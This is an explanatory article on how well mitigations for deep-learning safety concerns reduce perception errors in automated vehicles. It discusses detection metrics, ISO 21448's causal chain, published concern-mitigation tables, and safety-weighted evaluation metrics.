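# Evidence that mitigations for deep-learning safety concerns reduce perception errors

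## Perception networks, safety concerns and mitigations

An automated vehicle perceives the road with sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Deep neural networks use much of that data to identify things the rest of the software can plan around, such as a cyclist ahead on the right, the edge of a lane or a stop sign. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that nobody can write rules that cover every way a pedestrian may look, so engineers train these networks on labelled examples. But trained networks have unintended weaknesses that are hard to find.

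Safety engineers have catalogued the sources of these weaknesses, which they call *safety concerns*, and recommend *mitigations* such as more varied training data, confidence estimates, and monitors that run in the car. Recommending a mitigation doesn't show that it works. Judging the evidence requires defining some terms, starting with what a network outputs and what counts as an error.

### What the networks output and how they err

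An object detector takes an image and outputs a list of detections, each with a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class label such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, producing a map of road, vehicles and people. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) limits its catalogue of safety concerns to tasks like these, which yield many predictions per image. It excludes image classification, where the network assigns a single label to the whole image.

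*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes how two common detector designs work inside. The network first extracts visual features from the pixels, then proposes regions that may hold an object. RetinaNet, one of the detectors studied, starts from 163,206 candidate boxes for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. One part of the network adjusts the edges of each candidate, and another scores it against every class, including "background". Where several boxes overlap, a last step keeps only the most confident one. The detector can miss an object because no candidate covers it, because the classifier scores it as background, or because a badly placed box with high confidence displaces a well-placed one, and the final output doesn't show which of these happened.

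To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with reference boxes for the same images. They measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $B_p$ and the true box $B_t$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(B_p,B_t)=\frac{|B_p\cap B_t|}{|B_p\cup B_t|}$$

A box with the right label and enough overlap with an object, typically an IoU of at least 0.5, is a true positive. A box that matches no object, or only an object that already has a match, is a false positive, or *false detection*. An object without a matching box is a false negative, or *missed detection*. These categories are crude, since a pedestrian whose box reaches an IoU of only 0.45 counts as missed even though a car that brakes for that box may well stop in time.

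Suppose a test set holds 100 stop signs. The detector discards every box with a confidence below 0.5 and outputs 90 stop-sign boxes, 80 of which match a real sign. Its precision, the share of detections that are right, is 80/90, or 0.89. Its recall, the share of real signs that it finds, is 80/100, or 0.80. If the engineers raise the threshold to 0.9, perhaps 62 boxes remain and 60 of them match, so precision rises to 0.97 and recall falls to 0.60. *Average precision* (AP) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*). Mean average precision, the main metric in detection benchmarks, is the mean of AP over all object classes.

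AP is an average over everything in the test set, so two detectors with the same AP can miss very different signs. One may miss distant signs, while the other misses one in ten signs at close range. A benchmark may also differ from the conditions in which a detector is used. Miller and colleagues ran their detectors on COCO, the predominant benchmark, and on images from low-light scenes and from robots. The reasons the detectors missed objects on COCO did not reliably indicate why they missed objects in the other images.

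A vehicle's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. An ODD can set limits on roads, regions, weather or time of day. A car developed for motorways, for example, is outside its ODD on a mountain road. People describe ODDs in terms like "rain" and "junction", but the network receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues stress that no such description can specify every image that may occur within the ODD.

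### From a safety concern to a car that does not stop

The long-standing automotive standard ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction, but a perception network can cause a hazard without any malfunction. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases. It defines the "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, and it models how such an insufficiency can lead to harm.

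In an example adapted from Abrecht and colleagues, a car approaches a junction with a stop sign of an unusual design. The developers trained the car's perception network on images that contain no similar sign.

That gap in the training data is the **safety concern**. It leaves the network with a **functional insufficiency**, a tendency to miss signs of that design. The weakness has no effect until a **triggering condition** activates it, in this case when such a sign comes into the camera's view, possibly in low sun or fog. The detector then produces an **output insufficiency**, either no box for the sign or a box with the wrong label. If nothing later in the system corrects the error, the **hazardous behaviour** follows, and the car enters the junction without stopping.

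ISO's model begins with the functional insufficiency. Willers and colleagues at Bosch added the safety concern as a step before it. Their definition of a safety concern also includes properties that hide a weakness without causing it, such as inner workings that engineers cannot interpret.

A functional insufficiency can be a limit of technical capability or a gap in the specification. ISO's example of a specification gap is an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out. If nobody listed the sign, nobody will collect pictures of it, so even a larger training set may lack it. ISO calls a weakness a *potential* functional insufficiency until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. By that usage, most weaknesses that researchers report from image benchmarks are potential insufficiencies.

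Abrecht and colleagues give a second version of the missed-sign example, in which the trigger is an adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker designs to make the network fail. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a deliberate attack falls under other standards even if the network misses the same sign. Evidence that a network withstands patches therefore concerns a different trigger from fog or an unfamiliar design.

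A perception error does not always lead to harm. If the network mistakes the unusual sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. Even if the car fails to stop, it does harm only if something is in its way. A miss in a single camera frame may not matter either, since software that tracks objects over time can fill the gap. Similarly, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that a car can make up for a momentary lapse by braking harder afterwards, but a miss that persists as the car approaches an obstacle can become impossible to correct. They would therefore specify dangerous errors as patterns over time, for instance by the total time for which a detector loses an obstacle.

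False detections can also cause hazards. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, which creates a risk of being hit from behind. A mitigation that makes a detector report more objects can therefore reduce the hazard from missed objects but increase the hazard from false detections.

Working backwards from behaviour to cause is harder. Claims Journal (2025) reported that a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and past the extended stop arm while children were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle at which the stop sign and flashing lights were not visible. If so, a better sign detector would not have found them from there, although the behaviour looks like a missed stop sign, and the remedy lies in how the system treats a stopped school bus. According to the accident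 investigators of the NTSB, Waymo told the US road-safety regulator in December 2025 of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, but the recall does not identify which link between cause and behaviour failed.

### Where mitigations act

Mitigations differ in where they interrupt this chain. The table places common ones, with the unusual stop sign as the test.

| Link in the chain | Measures that act there | Effect hoped for at the stop sign |
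|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | Targeted data collection, label checks | The training images include rare sign designs |
| Functional insufficiency | Data augmentation, adversarial training | The network copes with signs that differ from familiar ones |
| Triggering condition | A narrower ODD, monitors for unfamiliar inputs | The car stays out of places with such signs, or the monitor flags the image |
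| Output insufficiency | Confidence outputs, tracking, redundant sensors, maps | A map lists the sign that the camera network missed |
| Hazardous behaviour | Emergency manoeuvre, handover to a driver | The car slows down although it has no confirmed sign |

Testing and explainability methods are missing from the table because neither acts on any link by itself. Some mitigations change the network, some act while the car is driving, and some produce knowledge.

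Data augmentation creates extra training examples from existing ones. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods, lists flips, crops, rotations, shifts in lighting and contrast, and the random erasure of image regions, which imitates partly hidden objects. The label must still be correct after each change. Mirroring a "keep left" sign, for example, produces a "keep right" sign with the wrong label. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the alteration to each training image, within set limits, that most misleads the network, and the network then trains on the altered image with the correct label.

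Both methods alter the network's parameters, so they affect its output on every image, not only the difficult ones. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training may lower performance on ordinary data or make the network less robust to some natural corruptions. Evaluations therefore need to measure any errors a method introduces as well as those it removes.

Mitigations applied during operation are meant to limit the consequences of network errors. Willers and colleagues describe how a trustworthy confidence signal would let the system give more weight to other sensors, start an emergency manoeuvre or, if the car has a driver, hand over control. But if a detector misses a sign completely, it outputs no box, so there is no low confidence score to trigger these responses.

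A *runtime monitor* can still help at that point. This separate component checks the network's inputs, internal states or outputs and flags or rejects those it classifies as unsafe. A second sensor or a map can also help. If the camera network is the only source of information about stop signs, its weakness is what ISO calls a *single-point* functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour. If the car also uses a map, the weakness becomes a *multiple-point* insufficiency, because hazardous behaviour then requires the map to be wrong at the same junction. The gain depends on how often the network and the map fail together, and on whether the car has a safe response available and enough time to carry it out.

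Some mitigations produce knowledge about a network. Engineers use tests to find conditions under which it fails. Willers and colleagues distinguish targeted tests of foreseeable problems, such as blur or a smeared windscreen, from field testing, which finds unforeseen problems by chance. Explainability methods give engineers some insight into why a network produced an output, for example by marking the parts of an image that contributed most to it. If these methods revealed that a network recognises stop signs largely by the pole underneath, the finding would be valuable, but it would not by itself make the car safer.

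Knowledge lowers risk only if someone acts on it, by retraining the network, narrowing the ODD, adding a monitor or refusing to release the system. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's summary of ISO 21448, developers must modify the system if they find that the risk fails the acceptance criteria, and monitoring continues after release. Anyone arguing that testing or explanation reduced risk therefore needs to identify the change that followed.

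This classification groups mitigations more by how they are used than by technique. For example, an uncertainty estimate can act during operation by slowing the car, but engineers can also use it to change the network by picking which images to label next.

### What a safety case asks of a mitigation

All this work feeds into a *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. It has a top claim, more specific claims beneath it, and evidence for each. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a worked example for a machine-learning component in a system that brakes for pedestrians. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They are built around a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated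 Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

In a safety case, a mitigation supports a particular claim, for instance that the car will stop at every type of stop sign in its ODD. Saying that a network was trained with augmented data supports this claim only if there is reason to believe that the training made the relevant errors rarer. The people who compile catalogues of mitigations say that such reasons are often lacking. Willers and colleagues wrote that the effectiveness of the methods in an earlier list remained to be shown. They also wrote, about their own list, that it was an open question when a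 concern is sufficiently mitigated, because for many measures nobody can derive the threshold that separates safe from unsafe. Houben and colleagues found that researchers had tested methods for keeping compressed networks robust mostly on image classification and small datasets, and had not studied their effect on object detection or segmentation for driving.

Newer experiments fill some of these gaps, but Abrecht and colleagues note that a mitigation and its evaluation are typically specific to one system and task, and need adapting before anyone can use them elsewhere. A method can therefore be sensible and widely recommended without having been shown to reduce dangerous errors. For example, augmentation may raise average precision by two points because the detector finds more parked cars, while it misses the unusual stop sign as often as before. Judging a mitigation requires knowing whether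 anyone compared the same system with and without it, and whether the errors that became rarer could have hurt somebody.

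## Reading a table that pairs concerns with mitigations

Willers and colleagues summarise their catalogue in a table of nine safety concerns and ten mitigations. The table has 24 links, each between a concern and a mitigation that might help with it. The links are based on the judgement of four engineers at Bosch, and the paper reports no experiments. Readers therefore have to look for evidence elsewhere, but first they have to work out what each link would mean if it were true.

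### Nine concerns and ten mitigations

Five of the concerns are about how the network behaves in the world. The training data may represent the real world poorly, and the world changes after training, for instance when new vehicle models appear. Nobody knows how the network will behave in rare critical situations. It may be brittle, meaning noise, rain or an attacker's sticker can change its output. It may also assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

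The other four concerns make it hard to tell how good the network is. Engineers cannot follow how it reaches an output. Test images may be near-copies of training images, as happens with consecutive video frames. Poor labels distort both training and testing. Standard metrics ignore safety. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, they count missing a pedestrian 500 metres away the same as missing one directly in front of the car.

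A data acquisition strategy starts from a list of the weather, roads and objects in the ODD, and engineers then check that the collected data contain them. Grey-box methods are explainability methods such as heat maps. Defences against attacks start from a specification of what an attacker can do. In updating, cars send back new data, developers retrain and validate the network offline, and the new version replaces the old one.

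The grid below shows all 24 links. The original table only lists them. The letters are an addition that sorts them by their main effect:

- R: reduces the network's errors
- D: helps the car to detect errors while driving
- M: measures errors, or makes such measurements more trustworthy
- I: informs developers about causes and gaps

A dagger marks a link that is in the table but missing from the paper's own description of the mitigation.

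| Safety concern | Data strategy | Confidence output | Grey-box methods | Attack defences | Testing | Analysis of results | Data splits | Labelling rules | Safety metrics | Updating | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data represent the world poorly | R | D | | | M | I† | | I | | | 5 |
| World changes over time | | D | | | | | | | | R | 2 |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | | | I | | | | | | | | 1 |
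| Rare critical situations | R | D | | | M | I | | | | R | 5 |
| Unreliable confidence | | D | D | | M† | | | | | | 3 |
| Brittleness | | D | | R | M | I | | | | R† | 5 |
| Test data too close to training data | | | | | | | M | | | | 1 |
| Dependence on labels | | | | | | | | R | | | 1 |
| Metrics that ignore safety | | | | | | | | | M | | 1 |
| **Links** | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 24 |

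The table lists five mitigations for each of three concerns and only one for each of four others. Reliable confidence information appears as a mitigation for five concerns and testing for four, while three mitigations apply to only one concern each.

A concern can have a long row of mitigations and still cause errors that none of them prevents. Brittleness, for example, has five mitigations, but a detector could still miss stop signs in fog. The attack defences target deliberate manipulation, and the confidence output does not help because a missed sign has no confidence score. Testing can show how often the detector misses signs in fog, analysis of the results may identify fog as the cause, and updating could add foggy images to the training data for the next version of the network. Cars already on the road would still miss the signs, even if the developers had filled in all five cells honestly.

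The example also shows that the list of ten mitigations is incomplete. It omits data augmentation, which many engineers would try first for fog. It also omits adding a second sensor, although the paper mentions sensor fusion as one use for good confidence values. A method's absence from the table is therefore not evidence against it.

### Checking the links against the text

Twelve of the links, or half, are easy to trace because the mitigation's description includes the concern's number. Labelling rules, for instance, mitigate the dependence on labels and support the argument that the data represent the world.

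The table conflicts with the text of Willers and colleagues' paper in three places, each time by linking a mitigation to an extra concern. The text links updating to changes over time and rare situations, and the table adds brittleness. The text links the analysis of test results to rare situations and brittleness, and the table adds poor data. The text links testing to poor data, rare situations and brittleness, and the table adds unreliable confidence.

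These extra links may well be sensible. Retraining a network on images it got wrong could make it less brittle, and confidence values probably can't be shown to be reliable without testing them. But the paper lists these links in a table without arguing for them, so a safety case that cites it for one of them has only a table entry as support.

For the remaining nine links, the mitigation's description does not name the paired concern. A few of these links are obvious from the content. For example, attack defences are linked to brittleness, whose definition includes adversarial examples, though it also includes ordinary noise, bad weather and rotated objects, which the link does not cover. For other links, the reader has to infer the reasoning. The table lists reliable confidence information against five concerns, but its description names none of them and covers only techniques for producing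 and checking that information. The reasoning is presumably that a network should report low confidence when an image is unfamiliar or distorted, so that the car can respond. This hypothesis is plausible, but it has to be tested on unfamiliar images.

### What the links would achieve if they held

According to the letters in the grid, seven links would make the network err less often, six would help the car detect errors, and the other eleven would only produce measurements or knowledge for developers.

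Some assignments are debatable. Willers and colleagues introduce the data acquisition strategy as a basis for testing, so its links could be marked M as well as R. Some attack defences flag a manipulated image without correcting the output, which would be a D. Grey-box methods inform developers in one row, but in the row on unreliable confidence they are meant to derive an uncertainty estimate from the decisive parts of the image.

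Changing a few letters would not alter the overall pattern. Three concerns (incomprehensible behaviour, poorly separated test data and metrics that ignore safety) have neither an R nor a D. This is reasonable because these concerns hide weaknesses, and the way to address a hidden weakness is to find it. But the absence of both letters limits what these rows can support in a safety case. For example, better metrics can support the claim that the reported miss rate counts the misses that matter, but not the claim that the rate is low.

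### Many concerns, one mitigation

Rows in such a table can share a mitigation, so they are not separate arguments. If confidence information turned out to be unreliable in a particular car, five of the nine rows would lose an entry. Every row would still have at least one, but two would be weak. The row for changes over time would have only updating, which helps only after someone has collected examples of the change and retrained the network. The row for unreliable confidence would have grey-box methods and testing, and the link to testing is one of those marked with a dagger.

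A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an assessor gives each mitigation a one-in-ten chance of not working. If five arguments each rested on a different mitigation, and these failures were independent, the chance that all five arguments fail would be

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. If all five rest on the same mitigation, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of failed arguments is 0.5 in both cases, so an assessor who goes through the concerns one at a time will not notice the difference. Most rows in the actual table have other entries, which softens the effect but does not remove it.

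The shared mitigation is also most doubtful in the cases where the table relies on it. Willers and colleagues cite a result that networks of a common type can be arbitrarily confident about inputs far from their training data. The table's links to poor data, changes over time and rare situations all assume that confidence will fall on roughly that kind of input. Willers and colleagues also say it is an open question how to tell whether a confidence measure is reliable in automated driving.

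The grid leaves out some dependences, so counting links underestimates how much depends on some of the most routine measures. For safety metrics, the paper suggests requiring that the network either detects every relevant object or signals by low confidence that it might be wrong. That requirement is of little use without trustworthy confidence values, yet the row on metrics has no entry under confidence. Data splits have only one link, but if the test images resemble the training images, every test result in the safety case is likely to be too good. Labelling rules have two links, and bad labels can also distort every test result.

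### Links from the literature

Engineers could try to avoid relying on the judgement of a few people by collecting the links between concerns and mitigations from published work. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) did this in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, using a mapping study, which classifies and counts the publications in a field. Their list is the earlier one that Willers and colleagues said had yet to be shown effective.

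A search of Scopus in September 2018 found 885 papers. Screening by title, and by abstract in doubtful cases, left 185, and a check of the full texts left 43. The full text of 28 papers could not be obtained. The review also excluded systems with a separate safety channel, and papers that used a network in a safety-critical role without reporting any problem with it. The remaining papers therefore cover methods for hardening the network itself, mostly by authors who already saw a difficulty.

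The study drew ten challenges and 54 methods from the 43 papers. The challenges resemble safety concerns but include development problems, such as getting training to converge. By the study's count, there are 79 links between methods and challenges, of which 65 came from the papers and 14 from the project team's own judgement. The stated reason for adding the 14 was to link every method to at least one challenge.

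The added links may be as strong as those taken from the papers. One of them connects adversarial training with robustness against adversarial attacks, which is the purpose of the method. The papers in the sample had tied the method to generalisation and to assuring safety-related properties. The study keeps the two kinds of link in separate columns, so a reader can see which ones a paper supports. Even the links that papers support need care, because only one researcher extracted the data from each paper and nobody repeated the extraction.

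Verification and validation has 19 links from the literature, while robustness against attacks has one. Adler and colleagues read these counts as a sign of how much work had gone into each area, which seems right. The counts do not measure how well the problems in each area have been solved. The team concluded that methods exist for all ten challenges, but considered whether they work "sufficiently well" to be outside the study's scope.

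The evidence cited for an entry can also come from outside driving. The only reference for data augmentation is a paper on recognising defects in the ground beneath railway tracks. Augmentation may also help a car find pedestrians, but an improvement in recognising railway defects would be weak evidence that it does.

In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) describe five insufficiencies of neural networks: poor generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. They arrange safety mechanisms by stage of development and leave the work of matching mechanisms to insufficiencies for the future. They also want metrics to show whether each mechanism succeeded, a step missing from a table that only links concerns to mitigations. But they equate reducing insufficiencies with increasing safety, which is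 in tension with their own remark that not every error leads to a system failure.

Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu (2022), in *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods*, warn that the available mitigations have serious drawbacks, such as a loss of accuracy or a need for expert knowledge. They pair concerns and mitigations almost one to one. They criticise earlier lists for overestimating what mitigations can do in practice, so they discuss the limits of each method and usually add a backup plan. This is more candid than only linking each concern to a mitigation, but the backup plans still make different concerns depend on the same method. Rejecting uncertain outputs is the last resort for images degraded by hardware or the environment, and it is also part of the mitigation for unfamiliar objects.

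Bakhshi Germi, the paper's first author, later revised the list in *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), which pairs eight concerns with eight mitigations. Some former backup plans are now the main entry. The mitigation for black-box behaviour is now to use safety-case arguments, which is circular if the safety case itself needs evidence that black-box behaviour is under control. A safety case can organise evidence from tests and operation, but writing one does not make a network easier to understand or less likely to miss a pedestrian.

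### Why the later catalogue has no such table

Two of the four Bosch engineers later returned to the subject with two new colleagues. They expanded the nine concerns to fourteen and dropped the table of mitigations. Abrecht and colleagues kept six of the old concerns, extended three and added two. The added concerns are side effects of choices made in building and training the network, and mismatches between what developers intend, what they specify and what the network does.

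The old concern about poor data became four concerns: the operational design domain is impossible to specify in full detail, the data cover it incompletely, they contain biases, and they may come from a different domain, such as another camera. This split shows that the old links were coarse, because the five mitigations in the old row did not all address each of these problems. For example, labelling rules that record who appears in each image may reveal that the data contain few wheelchair users, but they don't help when the production camera differs from the one used in development.

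Abrecht and colleagues left out mitigations deliberately. They separate the concerns (the problem space) from the measures against them (the solution space). They argue that concerns follow from the application and the type of task, so a company can reuse a list of concerns in its next project. But mitigations and their evaluations are tied to one system and task. For instance, a monitor tuned to one camera and one detector may flag different images if either changes.

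Their second reason is that the same error can have different causes, which call for different remedies. For example, an adversarial patch and an unfamiliar sign design can each make a detector miss the same stop sign, but a table organised by visible errors would put both cases in one row.

Several mitigations can address the same concern, and some can address more than one. Adversarial training and sensor fusion can both help against adversarial examples. Sensor fusion also supports uncertainty estimation and can help when detections flicker from frame to frame. When two concerns overlap, one mitigation may address both. For example, methods for detecting input drift apply both when the world changes and when the camera changes. Abrecht and colleagues treat these as separate concerns because engineers can control the choice of camera but not the world.

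The argument about transfer is persuasive for evidence, but it is a weaker reason to have no table at all. Knowing that sensor fusion is a candidate against brittleness is useful in any project, even if the measured benefit doesn't transfer. Without such links, each team must find the candidates again. A better table would follow the later paper's advice to developers of mitigations and state which underlying concerns each method addresses and to what extent. The 2020 table shows which concerns a method addresses, but not to what extent.

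### Using the table as a checklist

There are reasonable arguments for using a checklist. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, favour a table because it exposes concerns that no measure covers, and they add requirements that evidence must meet. They also note that the established safety standard IEC 61508 recommends measures in tables. An engineer who finds an empty row knows that nobody has proposed a measure for that concern in the project.

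A full row is much less informative. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022), who had both worked on the 2019 mapping study, examined the tables in such standards. These tables prescribe measures according to a safety integrity level, which rises with the risk. They found that the standards do not explicitly state how effective the software measures must be. The numerical targets for failure rates apply to random hardware faults, while the standards treat all software faults as systematic.

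They also compared the targets with what networks achieve. At level 4, a safety function may fail on between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ of the occasions when it has to act. Models for common classification tasks generally misclassified between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$ of their inputs, even after developers had applied many of the usual measures. These error rates are 10 to 10,000 times the permitted failure rate. The comparison is rough, because one wrong classification is not the same as a failure to brake, and a car sees the same pedestrian in many images. But it shows that a developer could apply every recommended measure and still fall far short of the target.

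Adler and Klaes therefore propose replacing fixed tables with an assurance case, an argument that the selected measures are sufficient for the particular system. This rightly requires a justification for each system, but an auditor must then assess that argument instead of quickly checking a table.

Willers and colleagues did not present their table as such a checklist. They expected all ten approaches to contribute to a safety case, but warned that the approaches differ greatly in maturity and complexity. A table in which every link looks the same does not show these differences. They did not specify when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, partly because many of the methods have parameters with no single correct value, and hoped that standardisation would eventually supply suitable processes and thresholds. Without these, a developer can complete every row and still not know whether any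 concern has been sufficiently mitigated.

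## Deciding what a mitigation must be shown to do

Judging whether a mitigation is sufficient requires knowing what it was supposed to change. The claim that data augmentation improves robustness does not specify which errors should become rarer, in what conditions, or by how much, so almost any result could count as support for it.

### A claim that a test could refute

A testable claim about augmentation might read as follows:

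> Adding foggy images to the training data reduces the share of stop signs within 40 metres that this car's camera network misses in fog. The network misses 1% when trained with the foggy images and 2% when trained on equally many images without them.

The claim names a mitigation, a safety-relevant error, a triggering condition, a system, and the size of the reduction against a baseline. Leaving out any of these lets a developer declare success too easily. If the claim didn't specify the distance, the network could satisfy it by improving only on signs too far away to matter yet, and if it didn't specify fog, by improving only on clear days. If the baseline network had trained on fewer images, the gain might come from the extra images rather than the fog in them. Without the figures, a fall from 2% to 1.9% would count as success. Whether 1% is low enough is a separate question that depends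 on the acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle.

Even a precise claim about a network is weak evidence about crashes until someone shows how the two are connected. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template. The first is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The second is that the detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

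Salay and colleagues fill the gap by splitting the probability of a crash caused by misperception into factors. For one type of scenario, such as approaching a stopped car, it is

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{error pattern}\mid\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{scenario, error pattern}).$$

A better network lowers the middle factor. The first factor depends mainly on where and how the car drives, and the last depends mainly on the car's speed, its brakes and other road users. The middle factor covers only error patterns that can cause a crash in that scenario, so a fall in the overall error rate may leave it unchanged.

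### Four levels of evidence

Researchers can measure a mitigation's effect at four levels, which differ in how close they are to actual harm. The examples in the table all concern a mitigation for missed stop signs in fog.

| Level of evidence | Example of a result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy metric | Average precision on foggy images rises by two points | Whether the improvement concerns objects that matter |
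| Safety-relevant error | The network misses fewer stop signs that the car is about to reach | Whether the rest of the system would have coped with the misses |
| Simulated driving | The simulated car drives past fewer stop signs | Whether the simulation resembles the road |
| Vehicle in use | Cars with the measure drive past fewer stop signs per million miles than cars without it | Whether other differences between the cars explain the result |

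A measurement closer to harm can still be weak evidence if it rests on few events. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a way of choosing where in the camera image the detector should run. Each version of the perception software drove 155 simulated routes three times, for 465 drives per version. The proposed method missed the fewest occasions when the car had to brake and caused the fewest unnecessary hard stops. It had two preventable collisions, while four alternatives had five to eight each. But if collisions were equally likely with two methods, ten collisions would split at least as unevenly as two to eight about 11% of the time. The paper therefore presents the experiment as evidence about braking behaviour, not driving safety.

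Proxy metrics are much easier to collect, and they would be enough if they reliably predicted what happens on the road. Several studies have checked them against simulated driving, with mixed results.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report how closely four metrics tracked the collision rate in an earlier simulation study of theirs. The correlation was 0.699 for mean average precision (mAP) and 0.806 for the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and size. It was highest, at 0.925, for a metric the team designed for safety. This metric averages NDS with a score for whether each predicted box covers the object as seen from the car and places it no farther away than it is. Squaring the correlations shows that, in a linear fit, mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates and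 the safety metric for 86%.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) is more favourable to the standard metrics. It found that mAP correlated strongly with driving performance in simulation, and NDS even more strongly. A metric based on how far detection errors shift the planned path did worse, even though it seems more closely related to driving. Its correlation with the number of collisions was 0.77. All the simulations used the same planner, and a different one might depend on other properties of the detections.

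Evaluators also have to check separately how well each metric predicts driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a 2026 comparison of planning systems, found no significant rank correlation between how far a planned path was from a human driver's and the driving score in simulation. A newer planning score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems, but the system that ranked third on it came fifth in simulated driving.

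These correlations come from comparing different detectors or planners. A mitigation changes a single detector, and the same relation may not hold there. A rise in mAP is therefore a reason to test a mitigation further, but it cannot replace a count of the errors the mitigation was meant to prevent.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

To count safety-relevant errors, researchers need a rule for which errors are relevant. One approach is to calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of the error. For a car travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary object at distance $R$, with reaction time $t$, the required deceleration is

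$$a=\frac{v^2}{2(R-vt)}.$$

A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 2.3 m/s² to stop before reaching an object 25 metres ahead, and at 5.6 m/s² if the object is 12 metres ahead.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use more general versions of this formula that allow for moving objects. They score a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required while it was missed, and count the miss as critical if that braking is 4 m/s² or more. They score a false detection by the speed the car would lose in braking for it. In one recording, a phantom object about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds, and braking for it would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

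The team applied these scores to three perception pipelines on two public driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for concern. On one dataset, counting errors would have ranked two of the pipelines in the wrong order. The pipeline with 36,239 phantom cars caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total than the one with 40,172, because its phantoms were more persistent.

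The scores' filter for possible collisions does not account for lanes or road edges. On the same dataset, roughly 90% of the missed cars that the scores rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

Another approach combines everything into one number. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a score that they first published in 2020. It is a weighted sum of a detection score $S_D$ and a tracking score $S_T$:

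$$S=w_D S_D+w_T S_T,\qquad w_D+w_T=1.$$

The detection score starts as the average of two standard measures, one that falls as missed and false detections increase and the mean overlap between detected and true boxes. The tracking score is built similarly from tracking errors and position errors. The method then applies stricter requirements to the boxes of nearby objects and lowers the score when the system perceives an object late.

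The largest correction is for undetected objects that come within a safety distance of the car. The method estimates the speed of a hypothetical collision and multiplies the scores for that frame by 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. In one example, the detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false detections, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could hit, so the safety score is 0.

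Volk and colleagues compared the safety score with mAP for three detectors, on real recordings from the KITTI dataset and in three simulated settings. Each cell gives mAP first and the safety score second.

| Test scenes | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI recordings | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Simulated motorway | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.19 |
| Simulated crossing | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.16 |
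| Simulated country road | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

The two measures often rank detectors differently. On the motorway, RRC had the lowest mAP and the highest safety score, because it found the fewest objects overall but the most that were relevant to a collision. On the country road, its safety score was slightly higher than YOLOv3's despite a far lower mAP. That scene contained only two objects, one of them too distant to affect safety.

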